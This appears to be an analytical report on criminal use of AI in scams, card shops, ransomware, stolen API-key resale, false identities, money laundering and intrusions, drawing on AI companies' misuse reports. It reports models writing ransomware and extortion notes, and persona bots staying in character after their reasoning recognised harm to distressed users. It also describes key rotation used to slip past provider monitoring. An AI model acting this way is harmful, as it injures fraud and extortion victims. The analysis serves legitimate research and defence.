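Anthropic's case includes no comparison of Claude's persuasiveness with a person's and no figure for users' losses. Some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. In a few sampled exchanges, the model's reasoning identified the harm, but its replies stayed in character.

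### Has AI reduced staff or increased losses?

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a scam network that was still recruiting workers while using ChatGPT, which suggests that AI is not yet replacing them in large numbers. The network probably operated around Poipet, a Cambodian town on the Thai border. Its members used ChatGPT to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs there, with flights, meals and visas included. They also used it to record workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and attempts to escape.

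So this network used AI to recruit and control the people whose work AI might have replaced. One network is not enough evidence to generalise about the whole industry, and a growing gang could buy more AI and hire more people at the same time. But the case fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues about the low cost of captive labour. The dating-app studio, by contrast, recruited paid gig workers by invitation and had no compound. Automation may therefore spread faster among businesses like the studio than among gangs that rely on trafficking.

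Loss figures cannot settle the matter either, because they are rough and none of the totals cited here separates scams that used AI from those that did not. According to NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, UNODC estimated that scams cost victims between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025 across East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand. UN News had reported estimates that put the industry's worldwide revenue at about $64 billion a year. Victims' losses and gangs' revenue are different measures, but the regional estimate should not exceed the worldwide one by so much if both were precise. Doyle and Moschetta cite a worldwide figure of more than $442 billion for 2024–25, from the Global Anti-Scam Alliance.

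Companies that analyse blockchains, the public records of cryptocurrency payments, can attempt that separation by identifying digital wallets that have paid sellers of AI tools and comparing the takings of the scams linked to them with those of other scams. These companies sell tracing services to banks and police, so they benefit from alarming figures. The larger difficulty is that a gang needs money before it can buy tools. Suppose a gang that already takes $3 million a year buys face-swapping software and one that takes $500,000 does not. The buyer would earn six times as much even if the software were useless.

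Such a comparison would show that successful gangs buy AI, but not whether AI made them successful. A better study would track the same gangs before and after they started paying for AI, alongside similar gangs that never did. Even then, a gang might start buying AI while it was expanding for other reasons.

### Warier victims and falling returns

If AI makes it easier to talk to victims, each gang could also earn less. As more people receive fluent approaches from strangers, they may become more suspicious, and more gangs will be competing for those who still reply.

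As an invented example, suppose a scammer spends $20 in labour on each conversation, 4 people in every 100 pay, and each payer loses $1,000. A hundred conversations bring in $4,000 and cost $2,000, leaving a profit of $2,000. Now suppose AI cuts the cost to $2 a conversation, but people become warier and only half as many pay. A hundred conversations bring in $2,000 and cost $200, so the profit falls to $1,800 even though labour costs a tenth as much.

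The result changes if the scammer can find more people to talk to. The original $2,000 would then pay for 1,000 conversations, which would bring in $20,000 and leave a profit of $18,000. Total harm can therefore rise substantially even as the success rate falls. The success rate is likely to fall because cheap conversation makes it worthwhile to approach less promising people. Whether wariness protects the public depends largely on how easily gangs can find new people who will reply, so the advertising in the Date Bait case may matter more than the chatbot behind it.

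There is little direct evidence that victims have become warier. The dating-app studio kept track of users who had begun to suspect a bot and paid people partly to calm such doubts, so suspicion was costing it money. In the seven-day experiment, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified the AI partner once the researchers told them there had been one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since most of those who had become suspicious during the week had accepted the partner's excuses. Alternatively, people who expected a machine may have been able to recognize it from the clues during the week, in which case public warnings might help.

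However, being defrauded does not reliably make people safer. False Witness targeted people who had already lost money to scammers, and the FBI warned that the operation exploited their wish to recover the money quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic do not report what share of conversations ended in a payment in any of these cases, before or after the operators adopted AI, so nobody can tell from misuse reports whether returns are falling.

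## Shops, customer support and logistics

Many criminals sell only to other criminals and never speak to a victim. They sell stolen card numbers, rent out ransomware or resell access to AI models. They spend much of their day on the same chores as any small online business, though police, hosting companies and rivals may all be trying to shut them down. These shops are therefore a good test of the second premise.

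### The work of running a criminal shop

Banks cancel stolen payment cards once they notice fraud, so shops that sell them have to keep testing which ones still work. Buyers complain when a card fails, and somebody has to decide who gets a refund. Dissatisfied buyers may take the dispute to a forum's arbitration section. *AI in the underground*, a study of forum posts by the security company Sophos, mentions a seller of AI hacking tools whose name had come up in arbitration after complaints, but who apparently settled them all and kept trading. Guarantee marketplaces are built around escrow, which limits such disputes.

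| Job | What the operator does | What it needs besides code and text |
|---|---|---|
| Site upkeep | Fixes faults, adds features, keeps intruders out | Servers that someone will rent out |
| Stock | Finds new cards and tests them | A supply of stolen data |
| Payment | Collects money and pays suppliers | Accounts or digital wallets, and a way to spend the proceeds |
| Complaints and disputes | Answers buyers and decides on refunds | A reputation for honest dealing |
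| Bans and lost servers | Moves the shop and tells customers | New hosting, and customers who trust the new address |

An AI model can do much of the work listed in the middle column, but the operator has to get what is in the last column from other people.

Replacing lost sites may matter more than it used to. Europol reported in 2025 that criminal markets and ransomware groups were splintering and lasting for less time. A hypothetical shop that loses its site twice a year and takes four weeks to rebuild it each time trades for 44 weeks a year. If AI cut each rebuild to three days, the shop would trade for about 51 weeks, or 16% longer. This example probably overstates the benefit of AI, because an operator who kept a copy of the software needs only new hosting, and customers still have to find the shop again.

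### Shops for stolen cards, data and ransomware

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a Spanish-speaking criminal was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to maintain and improve an invite-only site that tested and resold stolen cards. Claude Code linked the site to three outside services that check whether a card works, and wrote software that switched to another service when one failed. It also spaced out the checks to attract less attention. This help was mostly with infrastructure, because the tests sorted stolen cards for resale.

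Anthropic says such work would typically need a team of skilled developers. That is probably an overestimate, because ordinary websites often switch between suppliers this way and one competent programmer could write the software. The criminal was also maintaining an existing shop, and Claude Code did not supply the cards or the customers. Without AI, the criminal would probably have run a less reliable shop or paid a programmer. Good programmers may have been hard to hire, since booter operators had trouble finding competent staff. Anthropic gives no sales figures, so the effect on the shop's income is unknown.

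A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate ran a more elaborate card shop. According to Anthropic, customers reached it through a small app inside the messaging service Telegram, and its web address imitated that of the French national police. Each card came with details of the issuing bank and the cardholder, and a map showed where victims lived. The same system also provided a search service for several stolen French databases, including one with about 400,000 records from a telecoms company.

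The affiliate did some of the development work with Claude, using an access key stolen from a victim of the group's break-ins. The affiliate still chose what to sell and made some careless mistakes, such as exposing a server's address and the credentials that controlled several Telegram bots. Without AI, this person might have sold the data in bulk to an existing shop, or built a plainer shop more slowly. AI may therefore have helped one person both steal data and run a shop selling it, jobs that different criminals have often done. If that became common, it would reduce demand for some criminal services while increasing the number of shops.

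AI made a much larger difference to a British seller of ransomware. This person offered a basic program for $400, a kit with a control panel for $800 and a tool for hiding malware from security products for $1,200. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written the encryption or the evasion techniques without Claude. AI supplied the attack tool, and the seller advertised it by posting on several forums and sending videos of the product to potential buyers. Without AI, the seller would probably have had no product, unless they resold someone else's. Anthropic does not say how many people bought these products.

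Stolen documents are harder to sell than stolen cards, because a buyer may want only a few files out of millions. In March 2026 a forum member called Snow launched Leak Bazaar, a marketplace that promised to use machine learning to separate valuable files from useless ones, so that buyers could purchase part of a collection. Sophos did not test these claims. If they are true, the sorting would make unsaleable data saleable, which is a larger benefit than better shop software. But Snow also had a reputation that a newcomer with the same software would have lacked, with more than 400 posts and over 600 positive reactions in more than four years.

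### What ransomware groups offer their affiliates

Ransomware groups often work like franchises. An operator supplies the malicious software and a website for managing victims, and affiliates carry out the break-ins and keep most of each ransom. Operators offer extensive services even without AI. According to Sophos' *Ransomware groups evolve affiliate models*, the DragonForce group offers control panels, negotiation tools, file storage, a site for publishing stolen data, and support. In June 2025 the operator of the Qilin group announced a "call lawyer" button for affiliates, which the SANS Institute calls a pseudo-legal service intended to increase pressure on victims.

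The most detailed evidence about AI comes from a group called The Gentlemen. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) analyses part of the group's internal chats, which leaked in May 2026. The administrator, who ran the whole business, said that he had built the affiliates' control panel in three days with an AI coding tool, but that the user still has to understand the work and correct the code. He also told affiliates to ask an AI model, instead of the group's channel, questions such as how a particular firewall works. This was a very simple form of AI customer support, and it saved him time.

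The administrator kept the jobs that involved money and judgement. He selected targets, assigned them to teams, paid affiliates and took part in negotiations. In one negotiation, the group opened at $250,000 and settled for $190,000. One member suggested using a privately run model to sort stolen data, but another admitted to having no idea how.

Without AI, the administrator could have hired a developer to build the panel, or built it alone in more than three days. Under the group's advertised terms, affiliates keep 90% of a ransom and the administrator takes 10%, or $19,000 from a $190,000 payment. A few such payments would probably cover a developer's fee. AI may have helped the group open sooner, but the group could probably have started without it.

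The Gentlemen grew quickly. Ransomware groups claimed 2,279 victims in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the security company GuidePoint reported by Cybersecurity Dive. Qilin accounted for 13% of attacks and The Gentlemen for almost as many. The group's generous split with affiliates is an obvious alternative explanation. The leaked chats suggest that members judged rival programmes largely by their brand, the share they paid and whether they paid reliably. The administrator named DragonForce as one of only two programmes he would choose, although he had heard complaints about its software. If affiliates will put up with a poor panel from an operator who pays, a better share should attract more of them than a better panel would.

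Check Point Research obtained about 44 megabytes of what appears to be 16 gigabytes of stolen data, so other members may have used AI in ways the leaked chats do not show.

A group called GLOBAL GROUP made AI part of its sales pitch. *GLOBAL GROUP* (Büyükkaya, 2025), an analysis for the security company EclecticIQ, describes chatbots in the panel where affiliates negotiate with victims. The chatbots were meant to help affiliates who did not speak English, and Büyükkaya thinks they increased the pressure on victims and made seven-figure demands easier. One affiliate demanded $1 million within 48 hours, but this does not show what any victim paid.

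Much of the evidence for the chatbots comes from the group's promotional video, in which it also claimed that a common type of security software could not detect its ransomware. Researchers at another company, Picus Security, found very few new features, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims*. Without the chatbots, affiliates could have used translation software or asked a colleague who knew English.

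The group's larger problem was trust. Büyükkaya thinks it was probably a new name for BlackLock, whose reputation had suffered after researchers exposed its leak site and other criminals published the site's weaknesses. The new group then accidentally revealed its server's real address. It had claimed 17 victims by mid-July 2025, and ISACA's *AI-Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* later called it defunct.

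Other evidence suggests that AI has improved the wording of extortion demands. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) summarises the experience of S-RM, a company that helps victims respond to attacks. Established groups wrote more polished messages that showed a better grasp of psychology, apparently because of language models. Inexperienced groups still set unrealistic deadlines or published stolen data too early, which suggests that better wording did not improve their judgement.

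Anthropic found one criminal who also delegated some of that judgement. This person used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it, and may have affected at least 17 of them in a month. Claude read the stolen financial records to work out suitable ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote notes that cited each victim's figures and the regulations it might have broken. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling its data or threatening individual donors. A solo extortionist without AI would probably have sent a generic demand or spent days reading the files.

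Personalised threats count as help with the attack only if they persuade more victims to pay. Neither Anthropic nor Büyükkaya reports payment rates before and after the criminals adopted AI. Automated negotiation is of little use to a group that breaks into only a few companies a month. It could be more useful to The Gentlemen, who had published about 332 victims in the first months of 2026 and whose administrator was himself negotiating and carrying out some attacks.

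### The trade in AI access

Criminals who want to use the strongest commercial models need an account, which the provider may ban, so many buy or steal access. An API key is a long password that lets a program use a paid AI service and bills the key's owner. Companies sometimes accidentally leave keys in phone apps, public code or chatbots. Thieves search for these in bulk and also steal keys with malware. Brokers sell the keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to many customers and replace each key when it stops working.

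According to Anthropic, a thief can resell a stolen AI key or use it at the owner's expense, and the activity then appears to be the owner's. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen key for about three weeks, for the card shop and for further attacks. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) adds that a thief may also find source code, legal drafts and customer data in a company's AI account.

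The cover that a stolen key provides is probably the hardest of its advantages to get any other way. A provider that cuts off the key also interrupts a paying customer's business, so it first has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's. The hacker's software made this harder by rotating among several keys, so malicious requests blended in with legitimate ones.

Some sellers in this trade cheat their own customers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted access to Claude but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers. Rapid7 found similar problems with chatbots marketed to criminals. The creator of WormGPT shut it down in August 2023, but sellers still use the name for services that share none of its code and often pass requests to a commercial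 model.

Such scams make stolen access less useful than one would expect from the number of advertisements. Some buyers get what they pay for, including the dating-app studio, which obtained Claude through resellers in China. Sophos saw two sellers with no history on the forums quickly attract interest and endorsements, though the endorsements may be fake.

Criminals are only some of the resellers' customers. Anthropic says that Chinese AI companies used the same kind of reseller networks to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Some resellers also recorded their customers' conversations and sold them to AI companies. This legitimate-looking demand helps fund a service that criminals can use, much as ordinary customers help fund the hosting companies that criminals rent from.

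Selling access is infrastructure by the definitions used here, because many crimes can use it. But in Anthropic's cases, the thieves used much of the stolen computing for break-ins. One Russian-speaking criminal took keys from an AI company, automatically switched to them, and attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, and every attempt failed. So the resale trade can cause most of its harm through attacks, even when it is good evidence that criminals use AI in supporting work.

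Stolen access to a paid model is of little help to a criminal who already has a good free one. Members of The Gentlemen favoured Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, and one recommended a version of Qwen with its restrictions removed. Anyone with suitable hardware can run open-weight models like these without a stolen key. They are probably good enough for shop software and customer messages, so stolen keys should matter most for difficult break-ins.

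### Drugs, smuggling and other physical goods

Everything for sale in these cases is delivered over the internet. A drug dealer or smuggler also has to move something physical, and cases about stolen cards provide little evidence about that work. Researchers have also seen little discussion on underground forums of automating logistics.

AI could have maintained the website in Brazil where Levchenko and colleagues ordered pills and answered their questions, but somebody would still have had to make the pills and post them from India. If messages, listings and bookkeeping are only a small share of a dealer's costs, AI saves little, because the dealer still has to pay for the drugs and their transport.

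In Anthropic's closest case to logistics, the company disrupted an actor who used Claude while sourcing dual-use goods (products with both civilian and military uses) for Russian defence customers. Finding suppliers is desk work that suits a language model, and it can matter a great deal when sanctions make suppliers scarce, but it doesn't solve the problem of shipping the goods.

AI could also help physical crime indirectly, by improving digital services that criminals use. The Latvian SIM-box operators rented phone numbers to migrant smugglers as well as fraudsters, so anything that made their service cheaper would have helped both. AI companies would struggle to detect smugglers' own use of AI, because a request to translate a message about a lorry's arrival time looks the same from a smuggler as from a haulier. The lack of reports from these companies is therefore weak evidence that smugglers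 do not use AI. Official forecasts that traffickers will use AI to plan routes or manage stock are not evidence that they already do.

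## False identities, mule accounts and money laundering

Card shops, ransomware groups and romance scammers all have to move their proceeds to someone who can spend them. Florêncio and Herley thought this was the bottleneck in bank fraud long before generative AI. If it still is, an AI system that opened accounts or recruited mules could increase crime more than one that wrote more convincing scam messages.

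| Step | What has to happen | What is hard to get |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | The victim's payment reaches an account the gang controls | Accounts that a bank has checked and will keep open |
| Forwarding | The money moves on before a bank freezes it | People who will lend their accounts, and time |
| Conversion | A launderer changes the money into cryptocurrency | A launderer who will not keep it |
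| Spending | Someone exchanges the cryptocurrency for cash or goods | Cash, and a business able to hand it out |

A gang can skip most of the first three steps when victims buy cryptocurrency and send it directly, but not when they pay by bank transfer, as the victims in the Su case did.

### Opening accounts in false names

A bank or cryptocurrency exchange that opens accounts online usually asks for a photograph of an identity document and compares it with a selfie or a short video. A liveness check then tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. A gang can get past these checks by persuading a real person to open the account, inventing a customer, or taking over an account after its owner has passed them. Generative AI helps most with inventing a customer, because it can produce the document, the face and the video.

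In June 2025, police forces told the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, about criminals using false identities. In one country, according to FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, criminals merged details from stolen documents with their own to make "hybrid" identities, then opened bank accounts and got past facial recognition with them. In another, people selling shares in a fraudulent company used deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of people) and synthetic identities to register the cryptocurrency wallets that received the money. Investigators then had trouble identifying the wallets' owners.

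So false identities do get through, but FATF gives no figure for how many applications use them or how often they succeed. JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* reports UNODC's finding that deepfake content tied to fraud in Southeast Asia rose by 600% in early 2024, a sevenfold rise from an unstated base. The figure covers fraud in general, including deepfakes aimed at victims, so it is weak evidence about bank accounts.

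Anthropic has described two attempts to produce identities or accounts in bulk. In 2025 it found someone who had used Claude to build parts of a working synthetic identity service, but it did not report how many customers the service had or whether its identities passed any bank's check. In September 2026 Anthropic described a "fraud account factory" run by the same Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies. Bots signed up at exchanges and online marketplaces, using proxies to disguise their locations and paid services to solve CAPTCHAs. Software also completed the identity checks, and the criminal stored the verified accounts for later.

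Anthropic does not say how many accounts the factory produced or which steps used AI. Bots, proxies and puzzle-solving services were all on sale before generative AI, so any new contribution is probably in the identity check, which Anthropic describes only briefly. The same criminal also had a way to get verified sessions without false identities. Imitation verification pages passed victims through to the real check, and the criminal took over once they had completed it. Better deepfake detection would not have stopped this, because the victims used their own faces and documents.

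The best counts of mass account creation are for accounts that are easier to open than bank accounts. Anthropic attributes a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent Claude accounts to the Chinese company Alibaba, which it accuses of collecting Claude's answers to train its own models. The accounts relied on disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. These numbers do not apply to banks, because a Claude account cannot receive stolen money, but they show that requiring an email address and a payment card does little to stop a determined buyer. Anthropic can now require users who show signs of abuse to verify their identity, so it depends on the same sort of check that the account factory was built to pass.

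A gang could profit from automated bank account applications even if most of them fail. Suppose, with invented figures, that each application costs $5 and one in 50 succeeds, so a working account costs $250. If $9,000 passes through the account before the bank closes it, the gang has spent less than 3% of that money on the account, while the mule in Florêncio and Herley's example kept 10%.

This calculation may not hold, for two reasons. First, applications from one system tend to share features, so a bank that recognises one may reject the other 49 and close any accounts already open. FATF describes a bank that asked a company for photographs of its premises and found that the background closely resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier customer. Second, a bank can recover its loss from a mule but not from an invented person. Where banks reimburse victims, one of the banks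 therefore has to absorb the loss, which gives banks a stronger reason to keep out invented customers than to keep out mules.

Liveness checks may also be easier to beat than they look. The dating-app studio still paid real people to take its video calls, which suggests that faking a convincing live call was difficult or expensive for it in April 2026. But an identity check is short and involves nobody who knows the applicant, so it is closer to the brief face-swapped calls that scam insiders described to Gressel and colleagues.

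### A false employee who has to do the work

North Korea places workers under false names in remote technology jobs at foreign companies. Anthropic, which studied how some of these workers used Claude, cites an FBI estimate that the jobs bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. The workers have to keep up the deception every working day, whereas an account holder has to pass a check once.

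The workers used Claude to invent careers and degrees, adapt applications to job adverts and get help during coding tests. Once hired, they used it to do the job. Building the visible parts of websites and apps made up 61% of the activity, other programming and scripting 26%, interview preparation 10%, and work on servers and databases 3%. About 80% of the use was consistent with someone who already had a job. The workers also asked for help with emails and workplace customs. In one example reconstructed by Anthropic, a worker asks what an emoticon means.

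Inventing a career and rehearsing for an interview help to deceive the employer, so they count as part of the attack. Months of programming are mostly routine labour, though they also keep the deception going. On these figures, AI contributed most to the routine labour, which supports the premise that AI suits supporting work.

North Korea sent its technology workers through years of specialist study at institutions such as Kim Il Sung University, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic concluded that AI had removed this limit, because the workers it observed seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally without Claude. It also thought each worker could probably now hold several jobs.

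This conclusion may be too strong. Anthropic sees only workers who ask Claude for help, so skilled workers who rarely need it would hardly appear in its records. The FBI's figure covers the whole scheme, including workers who never used AI, and Anthropic does not estimate how many jobs AI won or saved. Still, the direction of the effect is plausible. If AI let a worker on $100,000 a year take a second job at the same salary, North Korea would gain another $100,000 without training anyone else. It would still need a second false identity, a second successful interview and a way to receive the wages.

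An employer who believes it owes wages sends them willingly and has no reason to ask for them back. Stolen money is harder to handle, and North Korea's hackers have relied on professional launderers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, called one of them, the Cambodian conglomerate Huione Group, a "critical node" for laundering the proceeds of their thefts.

### Mules and split payments

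Most fraudsters still need accounts that can take a victim's money and pass it on. In one of four scenarios that FATF describes, AI agents recruit and manage the account holders, make many small payments into hundreds of their accounts, and launder millions of dollars a month through online gambling and gaming sites. When a bank asks for an identity check, the criminals use deepfakes. FATF says that several of the scenarios come from real cases but does not identify which, so this one is evidence of what officials expect and may be based on a real case.

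If a network launders $3 million a month through 300 mule accounts, each account handles $10,000 a month, or about $330 a day, which would not look unusual for a small business. Somebody has to tell 300 people what to do, notice when one stops answering and find a replacement. A language model is well suited to this work, and to writing the job adverts that deceive new mules.

AI adds less by dividing the payments. Ordinary programs could schedule transfers before generative AI, and splitting payments does not reduce the number of accounts a gang needs. If banks close each account after $10,000, the gang needs 300 accounts to move $3 million, whether a person or an AI agent divides the money. AI could help more when something goes wrong, such as a bank asking what a payment was for. In another FATF scenario, criminals use AI to produce false invoices for professional services, so that transfers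 between accounts look like genuine business. A human forger could do the same, but more slowly.

Mules' cooperation is harder to automate. They have to hand over control of a real account or follow instructions until the money has moved, and they may keep the money instead. Most of the mules who spoke to Krebs handled only one transfer. If that is still typical, a scheme with 300 accounts has to keep finding new people, and an AI recruiter would help only while enough people remained willing or gullible. Invented customers could replace some of the mules, so it matters a lot how often false identities succeed.

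FATF describes a fraud in which criminals staged a video conference with deepfakes of senior executives and persuaded a company's finance chief to transfer $25 million. The authorities froze part of the money. AI had made the deception work, but the criminals lacked a quick enough way to move the proceeds. AI agents could have helped them keep more of the money by forwarding it faster, provided that the accounts were ready and the next bank did not ask questions.

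FATF found in 2026 that scammers often outsource laundering to specialists, and that 90% of jurisdictions name fraud as a major money-laundering risk, according to Outlook Business' *A new FATF report warns that AI-driven deepfakes have "industrialised" cyber-enabled fraud*. Scammers may also combine cryptocurrency with older methods, such as false trade documents and informal transfer networks.

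### Markets that supply trust

A scammer who hands $500,000 to a launderer cannot sue if the launderer disappears. Guarantee marketplaces exist largely to solve this problem. An analysis of blockchain data published by Asia Times describes them as advertising venues with an escrow service. The operator helps the parties trust each other but does not control the laundering.

In an ordinary sale, such as a stolen database, escrow can protect the buyer by holding back the payment. In laundering, the launderer receives the customer's stolen funds, so the escrow operator has to hold something of the launderer's, such as a deposit, to compensate customers whose money vanishes. The operator's reputation then matters more than any vendor's.

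Huione Group combined this service with ways of moving the money. It began as a currency exchange and later controlled a marketplace, Huione Guarantee (renamed Haowang Guarantee), a payment company and a cryptocurrency exchange. FinCEN's *Proposed Amendment to the Definition of Huione Group* (2026) explains that part of the payment company traded as a merchant on the marketplace, where it exchanged cryptocurrency to help move scam proceeds. The businesses shared cryptocurrency infrastructure, so it was hard to tell which one had handled a payment. Huione Group ran customer service for all of them through Telegram channels.

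UNODC described Huione Guarantee as one of the world's largest illicit online marketplaces, with more than 970,000 users, according to FullyCrypto's *Crypto Crime Rings Have Globalized, UN Warns*. Wallets used by the marketplace and its vendors had received at least $24 billion over four years. US officials gave a much smaller figure for illicit funds laundered by the group, at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, or about $95 million a month (AML Intelligence, 2025).

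The $24 billion estimate counts everything that entered the wallets, so money that passed from one vendor to another may count more than once. The $4 billion estimate is a minimum for money that officials linked to crime. Neither includes Xinbi, the other dominant marketplace of recent years according to the analysis in Asia Times. Huione's vendors kept advertising elsewhere after Telegram removed some of the marketplace's accounts in 2025.

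AI may make this kind of trust scarcer, and it does not obviously help a criminal to win it. A swindler can now run many fake vendors at once, each of which writes fluently and has a plausible message history. If trust does become scarcer, criminals will have more reason to pay an operator who vouches for vendors and holds the money, and established marketplaces will become more valuable.

### Turning cryptocurrency into cash

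Cryptocurrency had already made it much easier to move laundered money across borders before generative AI. Launderers previously depended on people in different countries who kept informal ledgers and settled debts with one another by hand. A cryptocurrency transfer replaces much of that work, so AI can save launderers little effort on the transfer itself. The difficult steps are getting money from a bank account into cryptocurrency and, later, from cryptocurrency into cash.

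Huione Pay, the group's payment company, has at some point had eight branches in Cambodia, and it advertised another in Laukkaing, a Myanmar town known for investment scams until a crackdown in 2023 and 2024. It held a Cambodian licence until March 2025. One scam compound had a Huione Pay shop, and according to FinCEN the compound's managers required payments inside to go through Huione Pay's successor, H-Pay. Branches like these need premises, staff, banknotes and, at least for a time, permission from the state. An AI model can write the licence application, but it cannot supply the cash or approve the licence.

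Gangs need less cash if they can buy what they want with cryptocurrency. A marketplace that sells stolen data, fraud kits and laundering lets a scam company spend part of its takings without converting them to cash. Food, rent, bribes and the owners' houses are harder to pay for that way.

The large number of sellers complicates the first premise. UNODC put the annual profits of scam centres at close to $40 billion, as JURIST reports. Huione's documented $4 billion works out at a little over $1 billion a year, or about 3% of that. Both figures are rough, and the $4 billion is a minimum, but gangs must have had many other ways to launder money. If a gang can always buy more laundering from another vendor, then laundering is a cost and no longer limits its income as a shortage of mules limited the gangs of 2010. AI that made laundering cheaper would then let gangs keep a larger share of what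 they steal, which would help them, but much less than removing a limit would.

UNODC gives more weight to laundering. In a summary of its 2025 findings, reproduced by Human Trafficking Search, it says new digital methods of laundering and underground banking have enabled criminal business in Southeast Asia to keep expanding and have attracted new criminal networks and specialist providers. On this account, better laundering increased the amount of crime as well as its profits. But a growing scam industry would also attract launderers, so causation could run both ways.

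### How much of the laundering evidence concerns AI

Huione's money laundering relied very little on AI. FinCEN treated Huione as a money laundering concern because it served North Korean thieves, served scam gangs and ran an illicit market. None of these three grounds depends on AI. Huione grew by using cryptocurrency, shared wallets, escrow and shops.

UNODC's July 2026 assessment discusses generative AI as part of what it calls a "criminal service infrastructure", but the uses that Fortune (2026) lists from it are convincing phishing messages, live deepfake calls and translation, all of which help criminals reach or deceive victims. FATF likewise listed AI deepfakes with phishing emails and messaging apps when it announced its 2026 fraud paper. On laundering, FATF offers scenarios in which AI agents forward money, imitate normal spending or search for weakly regulated countries, but it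 reports no measurements of them.

The marketplaces do sell AI. UNODC's list of goods on Huione included "AI-driven tools" alongside fraud kits, stolen data and malware, and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the same findings mentions deepfake services. The $24 billion total does not separate payments for AI from other payments. UNODC's evidence also covers what vendors advertise better than what customers buy. For its study of the region's criminal economy, UNODC (2024) mapped thousands of online groups, forums and marketplaces. This can show that someone offers a face-swapping tool, but it is much weaker evidence that the tool passes a bank's check. Customers could also use the same tool on victims, so its sale on a laundering market does not show that it is used for laundering.

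Investigators might be missing some of the AI that launderers use. Bank records show transfers but seldom show whether a person or an AI agent ordered them. AI companies can read a request for an invoice but cannot see the payment that follows. The lack of documented cases is therefore weak evidence that launderers do not use AI now, but it is stronger evidence about the past, because the period in which US officials say Huione laundered at least $4 billion began in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT.

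## Breaking into computer systems

Money laundering so far shows little sign of depending on AI, but many break-ins now depend on it. Break-ins are therefore the hardest test of the third premise, that AI's help with attacks matters less than its help with supporting work. By late 2026, criminals and spies were using AI agents to carry out large parts of their intrusions, and the strongest models had taken over a well-defended test network without human help.

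### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion has its own crime script. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, divides it into seven stages. The table combines two of these stages and takes its examples from Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report.

| Stage | What the attacker does | What AI did in one documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Identified email and remote-access systems and drew up lists of people to deceive |
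| Initial access | Gets in through a stolen password, a deceptive message or a software flaw | Set up servers and sent phishing emails |
| Foothold | Makes sure the access will last | Registered the attackers' own devices with the victim's cloud service |
| Passwords and privileges | Obtains an administrator's rights | Helped turn one stolen developer key into full control of a cloud system in about three hours |
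| Lateral movement | Moves from one machine to others on the network | Listed the machines and reused stolen passwords on them |
| Objective | Steals data, locks files or causes damage | Extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of data |

Negotiating a ransom, selling the data and laundering the proceeds all come after these stages.

An attacker usually has to get through every stage, so help with all of them is much more useful than help with one. In an invented example, an attacker has a 70% chance of success at each of the six stages, so the chance of completing all six is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the total rises to only about 15%. If it raises the chance at every stage to 90%, the total rises to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Real attackers can retry a failed step or choose an easier target, so the true gain would probably be smaller, but the example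 helps explain why an agent that can carry out a whole intrusion may help an attacker far more than a chatbot that only writes malware.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The matching produced 13,873 observations, and the median account had used AI for 16 techniques.

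| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's defences | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with preparation, which left them to carry out the attack themselves. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move through a network they had entered. During the year, however, use shifted towards the attacks themselves. Between the first and second halves, requests for help with developing tools fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while looking up accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data rose by 6.2%.

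The malware category is also broader than its name, covering custom scripts, software that manages accounts automatically, and ways to stop websites from recognising an automated browser. A criminal could use any of these to run thousands of false accounts, which is infrastructure by the definitions used here, so the 67.3% figure probably includes some infrastructure work.

The study cannot show whether AI helps attacks more than infrastructure, because it covered only accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse, 832 in all. A romance scammer who used Claude only to translate messages would not normally be among them. Guru and colleagues also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in enough detail to match to the catalogue, so the sample may overrepresent technical users.

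### How the risk score works

Guru and colleagues rated about 33% of the accounts in the study as medium risk or higher in the first six months, and about 56% in the second six months.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 that combines three signals: the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. The threat profile includes signs of intent and technical skill. The score adds the signals, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply them. For example, if each signal runs from 0 to 1, an inexperienced user with no evident malice might score 0 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact. Multiplying these gives zero, while an equally weighted average gives 0.5. They wanted to catch such cases because an amateur who accidentally produces a dangerous exploit still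 deserves attention.

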